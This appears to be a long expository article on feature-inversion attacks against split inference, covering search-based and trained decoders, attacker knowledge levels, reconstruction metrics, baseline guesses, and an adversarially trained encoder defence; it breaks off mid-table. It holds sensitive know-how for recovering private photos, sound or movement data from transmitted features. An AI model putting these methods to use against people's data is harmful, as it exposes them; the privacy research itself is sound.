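# Reconstructing raw inputs from neural-network features, and how it is measured as a privacy risk

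## Features, decoders and reconstruction error

Feature inversion is the reconstruction of a neural network's input from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. The network's first layer turns the raw input, such as the pixels of a photo, into a long array of numbers, the next layer turns that array into another, and the last layer produces an answer such as "bicycle". The numbers that one layer outputs for an input are that input's features, also called activations, embeddings or intermediate representations. A phone or camera can send features to a server instead of the raw data, and engineers often present this as a privacy protection. Researchers test the protection by trying to reconstruct the original picture, recording or text from the features. They report a reconstruction error, which measures how far the result is from the original, and commonly read a large error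 as a sign that the features are private. Whether a large error does indicate privacy depends on who attempted the reconstruction and on how well anyone could have guessed the input without the features.

### One photo, two computers

Take a phone whose camera app names the objects in a photo. Running a large network on the phone is slow and drains the battery, and a smaller network makes more mistakes. Uploading the photo avoids both problems but uses bandwidth and hands the picture to whoever operates the server. Split inference is the compromise: the phone runs the first layers and sends their output, and the server runs the remaining layers and returns the label. The layer at which the developer cuts the network is the split point. Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia (2021), in *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications*, a survey of the technique, call the part on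 the device the head and the part on the server the tail. Write $x$ for the photo and $E$ for the encoder, meaning the layers on the phone. The server then receives

$$z = E(x)$$

and never $x$ itself.

*Feature Coding for Scalable Machine Vision* (Eimon, Merlos and colleagues, 2025) lists surveillance cameras, connected cars, shop analytics and augmented-reality glasses among the uses of splitting a network between a device and a server. In 2026 MPEG, the standards group behind the common video formats, published a Committee Draft of a standard for compressing the features that such devices send. The features need compressing because they can take up more room than the original image. A 1024 by 768 colour image holds about 2.4 million values. One common type of detection network turns it into four feature maps of 256 channels each, which at their usual resolutions hold about 16.7 million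 values, seven times as many as the image. Matsubara and colleagues note that in most relevant applications the features become smaller than the input only in later layers, so splitting the network there would leave most of the computing to the device. Many newer systems therefore insert a bottleneck, a narrow layer, at the split point.

These sizes matter for the claim by Eimon and colleagues that split inference offers "strong privacy" because the device transmits features and no video. One reason, given by Matsubara and colleagues, is that features tuned to one task may lack information needed for a full reconstruction. But when an encoder's output has seven times as many values as its input, the output size does not force the encoder to discard anything. A bottleneck does force it to discard some information, but the encoder is trained for accuracy on the task, and that training does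 not steer it towards discarding what the person in the photo would want to hide.

The server can see $z$, and so can an eavesdropper on the connection, which *Data-Free Model Inversion to Split Computing* (Dong and Yin, 2022) also mentions. The server is usually assumed to be honest but curious, meaning that it runs its layers correctly and returns the right label, but also keeps the features and tries to learn from them. Encrypting the connection stops the eavesdropper but not the server, which needs the unencrypted features to run the rest of the network.

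### Two ways back to the photo

An attacker who holds $z$ wants a decoder $D$ that returns an estimate of the photo,

$$\hat{x} = D(z).$$

There are two general ways to reconstruct an input from its features. Researchers first used both in 2015 and 2016 to see what the layers of an image classifier retain.

The attacker can search. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, brought this method to split inference. It looks for an input whose features match the captured ones:

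$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \lVert E(x') - z \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x').$$

The attacker starts from a uniform image $x'$, runs it through the encoder, and measures how far its features lie from $z$. The gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels shows how to change each pixel to bring the features closer. The attacker makes a small change and repeats the process for a fixed number of steps. The second term, $R$, penalises images that do not look natural. He and colleagues used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth areas. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. When the phone runs many layers, the features constrain the image less, so the attacker needs a larger $\lambda$ to rely more on general knowledge of what photos look like.

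The attacker can also train a network to do the inversion. For this the attacker takes a public collection of images, obtains the features of each, and trains $D$ on the pairs:

$$D = \arg\min_{D'} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \lVert D'(E(x)) - x \rVert^2.$$

A decoder is trained before the first attack. A simple decoder can then invert each new set of features in one pass, while a search has to start again for every photo. The two methods can also be combined. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) starts a search from a rough image produced by a trained decoder.

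The two methods handle missing information differently. Suppose a picture has two pixels and is either black then white, $(0,1)$, or white then black, $(1,0)$, with equal odds. If the encoder outputs only the average of the two pixels, the feature is 0.5 in both cases. A decoder trained on squared error does best by returning $(0.5, 0.5)$, a grey that never occurs. In general, such a decoder returns the average of all inputs that share the same features, which for photos is a blur. In a search, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ all match the feature equally well, so the result depends on the penalty $R$, and total variation would favour the grey. A generative decoder, which builds on a pretrained image generator, would return one of the two sharp pictures and be right half the time.

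Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, study inversion as a service as well as an attack. For instance, it could let a person view the scene that triggered a camera's alert when only the features have left the camera, using the same decoder an attacker would.

### What the attacker knows

Which of these methods an attacker can use depends on what they know about the encoder. He et al. sorted attackers into three kinds, and later work has largely kept their scheme.

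| Attacker | Holds | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The encoder's architecture and weights | Search, since the gradient is computable; or a decoder trained on pairs the attacker computes alone |
| Black-box | Features for inputs of the attacker's choosing, or a stock of such pairs | A trained decoder |
| Query-free | Captured features and some idea of the training data | A substitute encoder, then a search through it |

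White-box access often requires only a download, because many products use a published vision network unchanged and an attacker can fetch the same file. Lei and colleagues call the assumption increasingly reasonable for this reason. Black-box access also takes little effort. Perera and colleagues collected features for 68,410 images before training and never queried the encoder again. Terms vary, and *From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses "gray-box" for a server that knows its own layers and can query the layers on the phone but lacks their weights.

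The attacker also has a prior, meaning what they know about typical inputs before seeing any features. If the app scans faces, the attacker knows that every input is a face, and roughly where the eyes will be. Liu, Wen et al. grade attackers by their prior alone. Some have a limited set of related images, some have a limited set from exactly the right source, and some have an unlimited supply from that source. Dong and Yin doubt that a real attacker would have the encoder's training data or anything close to it. He et al. found that an attacker with query access needed no knowledge of the training data, while an attacker without it always needed to know at least the data's distribution.

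Suppose the phone defends against reconstruction by adding noise to the features or deleting some of them before sending. An attacker who trains on clean pairs will do badly, because the features that arrive differ from those in training. An adapted attacker knows about the defence and designs and trains the decoder to account for it, which can be as simple as applying the same noise or deletion to the features in the training pairs.

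### Attacks with similar names

He and colleagues called their attack model inversion, a name that *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) traces to earlier work on recovering training data. The abbreviation MI is also used for membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in a training set. Feature inversion here means trying to reconstruct the one input that somebody has just submitted. Four other attacks are closely related to it.

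Training-data reconstruction recovers examples that a trained model learned from. A variant, which *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) lists separately, recovers a typical member of a class. Gradient inversion starts from the gradients that participants in joint training share, which are corrections to the model's weights, and looks for inputs that would have produced them. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) works with attacks of this kind. Attribute inference predicts a single private fact, such as who is speaking, directly from the features without rebuilding the input. In split learning, a client, such as a phone, trains the network together with a server. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the server sends back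 the gradients that the client uses to update its own layers, so a malicious server can steer the encoder itself.

Reconstructing an input from a trained encoder's features should in some ways be harder than recovering training data. He and colleagues point out that a model's weights do not depend on inputs submitted after training. An attacker can therefore learn about such an input only from $z$ and the prior.

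### Four measures of closeness

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, value by value. For an input of $n$ values,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

It works for anything that consists of numbers, including sound and movement records. For images most authors convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

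$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $M$ is the largest value a pixel can take, 1 or 255 depending on the format. Higher means closer. Ten decibels more correspond to a tenfold smaller MSE, and three decibels to about half.

MSE and PSNR both weight every pixel equally. If a reconstruction is perfect except for a number plate covering 1% of the picture, where every pixel is off by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its MSE is 0.0025 and its PSNR is 26 dB. That is a good score, even though the plate is hidden and may be the one thing the picture's owner cares about. A uniformly noisy copy could leave the plate legible but score far worse, at 15 dB.

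The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For a window $x$ of the original and the matching window $\hat{x}$ of the reconstruction,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + C_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factors of the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second factors compare contrast and structure together. The score for an image is the average over its windows, and 1 means identical. If flat grey of the same average brightness replaces a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.25, the PSNR is 12 dB. With the customary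 $C_2 = 0.0009$, the SSIM is about 0.014, because flat grey has none of the original's structure.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between two images in the features of a trained vision network, so it closely resembles the search attack above. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced it because a blurred copy is close to the original pixel by pixel but looks quite different to a person. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes the computation. Both images go through an image classifier. At each position in several of its layers, the program scales each image's feature vector to unit length, multiplies each feature by a weight, and takes the squared distance between the two vectors. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers. The weights are fitted to people's choices about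 which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. A lower score means the images are closer, and identical images score 0.

Perera and colleagues found that decoders with nearly the same PSNR can have very different LPIPS scores. They inverted the features of ConvNeXt, an image classification network, with several decoders. A baseline that maps features to an image in one pass reached 20.85 dB and their own generative decoder 20.78 dB, so the two attacks would seem about equally dangerous by PSNR alone. Their LPIPS scores, however, were 0.648 and 0.171. CLIP, a vision model that had no access to the features, classified 24.1% of the baseline's reconstructions and 80.6% of the generative decoder's the same way as the originals.

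The two-pixel example explains part of this. The grey answer is wrong by 0.5 at each pixel, so its MSE is always 0.25. The sharp guess has an MSE of 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.5, twice the error of the grey answer. A researcher who ranks attacks by MSE alone will therefore prefer the blur. LPIPS is not a definitive measure either, since Sun and colleagues found that all four measures agree only weakly with people's judgement of whether a reconstruction is recognisable.

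### The baseline guess

An attacker can produce a reconstruction without using the features. The best such reconstruction under a given measure is the baseline guess, and under MSE it is the average of all typical inputs. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* that an attacker who always guesses this average has an expected MSE equal to the variance of the data, regardless of the encoder.

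Suppose photos have pixel values between 0 and 1, and each pixel varies from photo to photo with a standard deviation of 0.25. Guessing the average image for every photo then gives an MSE of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, which is a PSNR of $10\log_{10}(1/0.0625)$, or about 12 dB. An attacker can reach that score without learning anything about the individual photo. A decoder with an MSE of 0.01, or 20 dB, removes 84% of this baseline error, and all of that improvement comes from the features.

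Now suppose the photos are passport portraits, all framed and lit alike, so that the standard deviation at each pixel is only 0.1. Guessing the average portrait every time gives an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 dB, so a reconstruction at 20 dB, which showed a serious leak for varied photos, is no evidence of one here. If a paper reports a reconstruction at 15 dB as evidence of privacy but omits this baseline, readers can't tell whether the attack recovered half the variation in the data or did worse than guessing the average image. A paper can easily avoid this by computing the average image and its error on the same test set and reporting that error beside the attack's.

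An average over a test set can also hide the leak of an individual photo. If one person's photo is reconstructed at 30 dB and another's at 10 dB, the first has leaked almost completely, but the average PSNR is 20 dB, which describes neither photo. Averaging the MSEs, 0.001 and 0.1, and converting the result to PSNR gives about 13 dB.

### One decoder or every attacker

A typical experiment trains one decoder, or a handful, and reports the reconstruction error. The result shows that an attacker can reconstruct the input at least this well, but it does not limit how much better another attacker could do. A high error may mean either that the encoder destroyed the information or that the decoder failed to use it.

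A phone could shuffle the pixels of every photo into one fixed, secret order and send the result. A decoder designed to assume that neighbouring features describe neighbouring parts of the picture will return a blurred image, with an error near the baseline. But the shuffle destroys no information, so an attacker with enough pairs of original and shuffled photos can work out where each pixel went and recover every photo with zero error. The same encoder can therefore look private or insecure depending on the decoder used to test it. Maeng and colleagues note that many encodings their designers thought private have turned out to be vulnerable, so passing a limited set of attacks is unreliable evidence of privacy.

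A guarantee is a mathematical statement about all decoders, including those nobody has built. For MSE, it would be a number $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{n}\lVert D(z) - x\rVert^2 \ge b \quad \text{for every } D.$$

The largest $b$ for which this holds is the average uncertainty about each value of $x$ that remains once $z$ is known. Nobody can calculate it directly for real photos, because that would require knowing how likely every possible photo is (the prior). Guarantees therefore depend on a controlled amount of noise that the device adds to the features, and on assumptions about the prior. They also apply only to the measure they are stated in. Maeng and colleagues caution that a bound on MSE does not necessarily protect against attacks that infer a property of the input.

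Differential privacy is the best-known guarantee of another kind. It limits how much the output of a randomised procedure can depend on one person's data. A procedure $A$ satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(X') \in S].$$

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's participation makes no outcome more than about 10.5% more likely. The guarantee does not depend on a decoder, a prior or a reconstruction error, so it holds against attackers of any skill. It suits statistics over many people, where one record has little effect on the result. In split inference, the dataset is a single photo, so any two photos count as datasets that differ in one record. A cat photo and a street photo would then have to produce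 features with almost the same probabilities, and the server could not tell them apart well enough to label them. Maeng and colleagues reject differential privacy for this use because it damages accuracy, and instead derive a limit on the reconstruction error itself.

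## Images recovered from the layers of a classifier

The first people to recover photos from a modern image classifier were testing an idea about how classifiers work, not studying privacy. Researchers expected a classifier's successive layers to discard details such as the exact lighting and camera angle, because the network doesn't need them to name the object in a photo.

### A search that starts from noise

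In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014; conference version 2015), Mahendran and Vedaldi studied a close copy of AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photos. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each output depends on every input. A photo enters as 154,587 values and is reduced to 69,984 after the first layer, 9,216 after the fifth and 4,096 after the sixth. The last layer outputs 1,000 scores, one per class.

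For each layer, Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for an image $x'$ whose features match the features $z$ of the original photo. Apart from a fixed rescaling of the image, they minimised

$$\frac{\lVert E(x') - z\rVert^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2} \;+\; \lambda_\alpha \sum_i |x'_i|^6 \;+\; \lambda_V R_V(x').$$

The fraction is the mismatch between the two sets of features. Dividing by $\lVert z\rVert^2$ puts all layers on a similar scale, whatever the size of their numbers. The sum of sixth powers grows steeply when a pixel strays far from the average brightness, which keeps the image within a normal range. The last term is total variation, here with an adjustable exponent:

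$$R_V(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ controls how much the penalty for a sharp edge differs from the penalty for a gradual one. Suppose a row of pixels goes from black (0) to white (1). With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1 whether the change happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the ten steps, so the search tends to produce gradual transitions. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta = 1$ left isolated spikes in the image at the points where the network's pooling layers sample it. Switching to $\beta = 2$ removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

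The search begins with random noise, and each step follows a running average of recent gradients. The program cuts the step size tenfold every few hundred steps until the image settles. The only information about photos built into the procedure is the crude preference for smooth images of normal brightness.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photos that were not used to train the classifier from the features in its layers. They describe the first few layers as essentially an invertible code of the image. Reconstructions from all five convolutional layers were photographically faithful but grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were collages of parts that resembled the original without matching it. For example, the reconstructions of a flamingo photo from the last layers showed several flamingos, or pieces of flamingo, at different places and sizes.

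Mahendran and Vedaldi measured error between features rather than between images, so their figures do not show this decline. They expressed the error as a percentage of the typical distance between the features of two different photos. On that scale the error was 10.0% at the first convolution and 8.5% at the last layer, so the last layer looks slightly easier to invert. Its thousand class scores are easy to match, but many images match them. When they cut the smoothing weight a hundredfold, the last layer's error fell to 5.3%, but with much weaker smoothing the images hardly resembled photos. An attacker therefore cannot tell from a close feature match that the reconstructed image is right.

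The smoothing weight also rose with depth, from 0.5 for the earliest steps of the network to 5 for the middle ones and 50 for the rest. These values were chosen partly by looking at which images came out best.

### A decoder trained once, and why it blurs

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with decoders trained to reconstruct ImageNet photos from their AlexNet features, one decoder for each layer. The decoder for the final layer had three fully connected layers, then five layers that each doubled the resolution, producing an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Training took 15 to 60 passes through the data, with more for deeper layers. A trained decoder inverted a photo in about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 seconds for the search. The decoders also did not need the encoder's gradient,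 so they worked on encoders that have none.

They trained the decoder to minimise squared error in the pixels. In the two-pixel example such a decoder did best by returning grey, and a short calculation shows why the same holds for photos. Fix one set of features $z$, and let $m(z)$ be the average of all photos that produce it, weighted by how common they are. For any guess $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - f\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - m(z)\rVert^2 \mid z\right] + \lVert m(z) - f\rVert^2 .$$

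The first term on the right is the spread among the photos that share these features, and it doesn't depend on the guess. The second term is zero only when $f = m(z)$, so the best decoder returns the average photo $m(z)$.

Averaging blurs sharp edges. Suppose the features show that a black area meets a white one, but leave four equally likely positions for the border, one pixel apart. The edge is sharp in each candidate photo, but in the average, the pixels across the border have brightness 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which looks like blur. Fine texture suffers more, since hair or grass in slightly different positions averages out to a flat tone. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore took the amount of blur as a sign of how much the layer had discarded. This assumes a near-ideal decoder, because one that is too small or poorly trained also produces blur. Their follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual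 Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), attributes the over-smoothed results to averaging. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) recounts that the remedy was an extra training signal, which rewards the decoder when a second network, trained to tell real photos from reconstructions, classifies its output as real.

A trained decoder also adds details that the features do not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this on three older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from greyscale copies. One of them, HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), records only the directions of edges in small cells. The decoder still produced colour pictures, and all of the colour came from what it had learned about photos in general. Sky, sea, grass and trees usually came out in the right colour, but people sometimes stayed grey, and colours were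 occasionally wrong. An attacker's decoder can therefore fill in facts that the device never sent, but a plausible detail in a reconstruction may also be a guess.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also compared methods for reconstructing images from HOG features. They divided the pixel distance between original and reconstruction by the average distance between two unrelated photos. Their decoder scored 0.24, and the search by Mahendran and Vedaldi scored 0.63. Guessing the average photo every time would score roughly 0.7, since two random photos lie about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from each other as each lies from the average. By pixel error, the search therefore did little better than guessing the average photo, even though the features held a good deal of information about the image.

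On AlexNet the two methods went wrong in different ways:

| Features taken after | Number of values | Search | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 69,984 | Nearly the original photo | Nearly the original photo |
| Fifth layer | 9,216 | Faithful but fuzzy | Very similar, fine detail gone |
| Sixth and seventh layers | 4,096 | Similar parts, rearranged | Blurred, with the right colours and rough positions |
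| Eighth layer | 1,000 | Some parts, repeated in different places | Blurred, still with colours and rough positions |

The decoder's error roughly doubled between the fifth layer and the sixth, where the fully connected layers begin. The 1,000 class scores still revealed the colours of the scene and the positions of its large objects. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a red apple green or blue in a photo, the decoder recovered the new colour from the scores. Setting the five highest scores to zero made little difference to the picture, because most of the information was in the tiny scores of hundreds of other classes. The reconstruction from the sixth layer hardly changed when they kept only which features were active and gave them all the same value.

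### The same methods as an attack

He and colleagues applied both methods to split inference in 2019 and asked what a dishonest server could recover. They used two standard sets of small images. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they used LeNet, a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photos in ten classes, they used a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. They split the networks after an early, a middle or a late convolutional layer.

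The white-box attacker ran a search much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's. It took 500 steps for shallow layers and 5,000 smaller steps for deep ones, with $\beta = 1$ in the smoothing penalty. The black-box attacker trained a decoder, and He and colleagues varied its training images, using the classifier's own training images, other images from the same source, or random noise.

The query-free attacker needs a substitute encoder to search through. As the server, it holds the remaining layers, so it trains the substitute until the two together classify images correctly. But many different encoders could lead the later layers to the right label, so the substitute's features may not mean the same thing as the real encoder's.

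For CIFAR-10 the results were as follows, with PSNR in decibels first and SSIM second:

| Attacker | Split after layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box search | 37.6 / 1.00 | 19.5 / 0.69 | 13.4 / 0.16 |
| Decoder, classifier's own training images | 49.9 / 1.00 | 19.8 / 0.69 | 15.4 / 0.31 |
| Decoder, other images from the same source | 49.0 / 1.00 | 19.4 / 0.68 | 14.0 / 0.22 |
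| Decoder, random noise | 48.6 / 1.00 | 12.8 / 0.29 | 12.4 / 0.04 |
| Query-free, same training images, known architecture | 21.2 / 0.91 | 12.7 / 0.18 | 11.1 / 0.04 |
| Query-free, other images, unknown architecture | 13.1 / 0.16 | 11.3 / 0.05 | 11.5 / 0.08 |

A flat patch in CIFAR-10's average colour would score about 12 dB, so several of the entries on the right amount to no reconstruction. With a split after the first layer, the decoders recovered almost all of the image. The decoder trained on random noise did as well there as the others because this layer's output, taken before the activation function, is a linear function of the image. It has 64 numbers at each position where the image has three, and a decoder can learn to undo such a function from any inputs.

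He and colleagues treated an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable, and a similar cut-off appears in later work. Sepehri, Pad and colleagues (2024) proposed *PriPHiT*, a defence for networks that a device and a server train together. It lowered the SSIM of reconstructed faces from 0.89 to 0.29, and they called the attack unsuccessful, citing an earlier paper. The last column of the table shows that such a cut-off is unreliable. The same sixth-layer features from the same encoder count as leaking (0.31) when the decoder was trained on the classifier's own training images, but as safe (0.22) when it was trained on other images from the same source.

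*A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) still uses the same two kinds of attacker, one with a trained inverse and one with a white-box search.

### Whether a deeper split point protects

He and colleagues found that reconstructions got worse as the split point moved deeper, with a sharp drop in quality at the first fully connected layer. They advised developers to run more layers on the device, including at least one fully connected layer. They acknowledged that this would require more computation on the device, because fully connected layers usually come after all the convolutional layers.

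A server that receives the fourth layer's output computes the fifth layer's output itself, so it cannot have less information about the input than a server that receives only the fifth. Splitting the same network at a deeper layer therefore never leaks more to the best possible attacker, but it may leak just as much if the extra layers are reversible.

Dosovitskiy and Brox had good evidence that AlexNet's layers throw detail away. They trained the same encoder and decoder together to reproduce photos, instead of using the encoder trained for classification. The 9,216 values after the fifth layer were then enough to reconstruct a photo almost perfectly. The ordinary classifier's fifth layer gave a worse reconstruction. Since it has the same number of values, the training for classification must have removed detail, or at least stored it in a form that their decoder could not use. The gap was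 wider at the fully connected layers.

The same pattern would appear if the layers lost no information and only the attacks got weaker with depth. The attacks probably do get weaker. A search has to work back through more nonlinear layers, with more places to get stuck. A decoder has to learn a more complicated function from the same number of examples, and a query-free attacker has to guess more layers.

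He and colleagues' results include attacks that understated how much the features revealed. After the fourth layer on CIFAR-10, a decoder trained on real images scored 19.8 dB, while one trained on noise scored 12.8 dB, barely better than a flat patch. Anyone who had run only the second attack would have wrongly concluded that four layers are enough to hide a photo. On MNIST, after the second convolutional layer, the trained decoder reached 20.4 dB and the white-box search 15.1 dB, an error more than three times larger. The white-box attacker knew more but did worse, which can only be a fault of the method, since that attacker could also train a decoder.

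The layer-by-layer test behind the advice on fully connected layers has the same problem. He et al. ran it on LeNet with the query-free attack, the weakest of their three. They attributed the sharp drop in reconstruction quality to the way a fully connected layer mixes the whole image and usually outputs fewer numbers than it receives. Shrinking the output can destroy information, but mixing alone does not, just as secretly shuffling an image's pixels does not. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already recovered blurred images, with colours and layout, from behind three fully connected layers. Such images might be harmless if the secret is the text of a letter, but less so if it is whether a person is lying in a bed.

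Measured leakage can rise with depth. In the last row of the table, the reconstruction after the sixth layer scores slightly higher than the one after the fourth, although both are at the level of a blind guess. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained encoder and decoder together, the best pictures came from the fourth layer, not the first. They attributed this to the deeper network, which can learn more about what photos look like. If a later layer of a fixed encoder seems to leak more than an earlier one, the attack on the earlier layer was probably poor.

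Newer attacks recover more from deep layers, although reconstructions still get worse with depth. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) tests the 2014 search and its own generative decoder on the same late convolutional layer of AlexNet. The search's reconstructions scored 13.6 dB, and a separate classifier recognised none of them correctly. The decoder's scored 20.6 dB, and the classifier recognised 28.8% correctly. A developer who had relied on the older search would therefore have badly underestimated how much that layer reveals. On ResNet-50, a more modern network, the classifier recognised 71.3% of the decoder's reconstructions from an early layer and 36.8% from one of the last.

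Researchers also disagree about whether depth protects privacy in language models. *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) measured privacy with one simple decoder and reports a score that rises with depth, reaching its maximum of 100 at the deepest cut. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) takes the opposite view in its title. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026) found that its own attack failed at certain depths, but warns against counting this as protection because stronger attacks can recover prompts from deep layers.

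## An encoder trained against a decoder, for sound, images and movement records

The encoders in the attacks described so far were trained only to predict the correct label. A developer who controls the encoder's training can add a second objective that makes the features hard to invert. To do this directly, the developer trains a decoder alongside the encoder and adjusts the encoder to make the decoder's reconstructions worse. Liu, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Adversarial Network*, built such a system for sound clips, images and movement records, and used reconstruction error as their general measure of privacy.

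### Why they chose reconstruction error

One of their examples is a shopper who photographs a product to find out where to buy it. The picture may also show a face or personal belongings in the background, which the service does not need. Every user's phone carries a copy of the encoder, so Liu and colleagues assume that an attacker has one too and can compute the features of any input. Under their definition, an encoder $E$ is private if even the best attacker $A$ learns little from its output:

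$$\min_E \max_A \; \mathrm{leak}(A, E).$$

Nobody can try every attacker, and they add that measuring the leak is itself an open problem. They therefore use two particular attackers. One predicts a private attribute that the user has named in advance, such as identity, and its accuracy measures the leak. The other is meant to cover everything the user did not name. It reconstructs the raw input, and the reconstruction error measures the leak.

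They use reconstruction error because raw data contains all the information there is to protect, and because its difference from the reconstruction is intuitive and easy to compute. Earlier work, including Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, had also shown that an attacker can rebuild inputs from features tuned for accuracy, so the threat is realistic.

The argument that raw data contains everything works only for small errors. An error of zero means that every secret in the input has leaked, but a large error does not mean that every secret is safe, because a secret may be a small part of the input, like the number plate in the photo. If a microphone records a loud doorbell over a quiet conversation, an attacker can recover every word and still have a large error because the doorbell was reconstructed badly.

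### Four networks and one loss

The system has an encoder and three networks that read its features. The encoder stacks convolutional, pooling and batch normalisation layers. Pooling keeps only the largest or average value in each small area, and batch normalisation shifts and rescales each feature. Liu and colleagues say both help protect privacy. Pooling does discard detail, but decoders still recovered good likenesses from the fifth layer of AlexNet, which also uses pooling. Batch normalisation in a deployed encoder normally applies a fixed shift and scale, which a decoder can learn to undo.

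The task classifier $T$ predicts the label that the service needs. The attribute classifier $A$ predicts the private attribute. The reconstructor $D$ is the encoder turned upside down, with layers that enlarge the features step by step into an estimate of the raw input. For a batch of $m$ inputs $x_i$ with task labels $y_i$ and private labels $s_i$, the three costs are

$$C_{\text{task}} = \sum_{i=1}^m H\big(y_i, T(E(x_i))\big), \qquad C_{\text{attr}} = \sum_{i=1}^m H\big(s_i, A(E(x_i))\big), \qquad C_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{i=1}^m \lVert x_i - D(E(x_i))\rVert^2.$$

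Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when a classifier gives the correct label a high probability. (Liu and colleagues number the two privacy costs and swap the numbers partway through the paper, so descriptive names are safer.) The encoder's training combines the three:

$$C_{\text{sum}} = \lambda_1 C_{\text{task}} - \lambda_2 C_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_3 C_{\text{attr}}.$$

The minus signs reward the encoder when the reconstructor and attribute classifier do badly, and the weights set how much each aim counts. With $\lambda_3 = 0$, the encoder trains against the reconstructor alone, which requires no private labels.

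The training alternates between improving these two adversaries and improving the encoder:

1. Draw a batch of training inputs.
2. Adjust the encoder and the task classifier to lower $C_{\text{task}}$.
3. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the attribute classifier to lower $C_{\text{attr}}$.
4. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the reconstructor to lower $C_{\text{rec}}$.
5. Run steps 2 to 4 three times in all.
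6. Hold both adversaries fixed and adjust the encoder and the task classifier once to lower $C_{\text{sum}}$.

The procedure then returns to step 1 with a new batch. Liu and colleagues chose three rounds through experiments so that the networks would converge at similar speeds. They warn that badly synchronised training degrades the model.

### Six tasks and the methods they compared

| Task | Data | Private label | Task accuracy, trained against the reconstructor alone |
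|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 70,000 images | None | 83.1–99.8% |
| Objects in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 60,000 images | None | 70.5–89.3% |
| Objects in 5 classes (ImageNet) | 65,000 images | None | 81.8–99.2% |
| Sound events in 9 classes (UbiSound) | 7,500 clips | None | 83.6–98.1% |
| Human activity in 7 classes (Har) | 10,000 accelerometer and gyroscope records | Which of 33 people | 78.6–98.5% |
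| Driver behaviour in 10 classes (StateFarm) | 22,424 images | Which of 26 drivers | 77.8–98.6% |

The ranges presumably cover different settings of the weights. The encoder could be trained against both adversaries at once only on the two tasks with private labels, where this gave 85.1–99.3% on Har and 87.3–99.8% on StateFarm.

The UbiSound encoder was trained on 6,000 clips and tested on the other 1,500. Liu and colleagues identify background voices and clues to the surroundings as the private content of these clips. They did not test for either, so the reconstruction error serves as a proxy for both. The movement records in Har were split at random into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The specified private attribute in these records is the person's identity, and the unspecified one is individual habit. The StateFarm encoder was trained on 18,000 images of drivers and tested on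 4,424, with face and gender as the unspecified private attributes.

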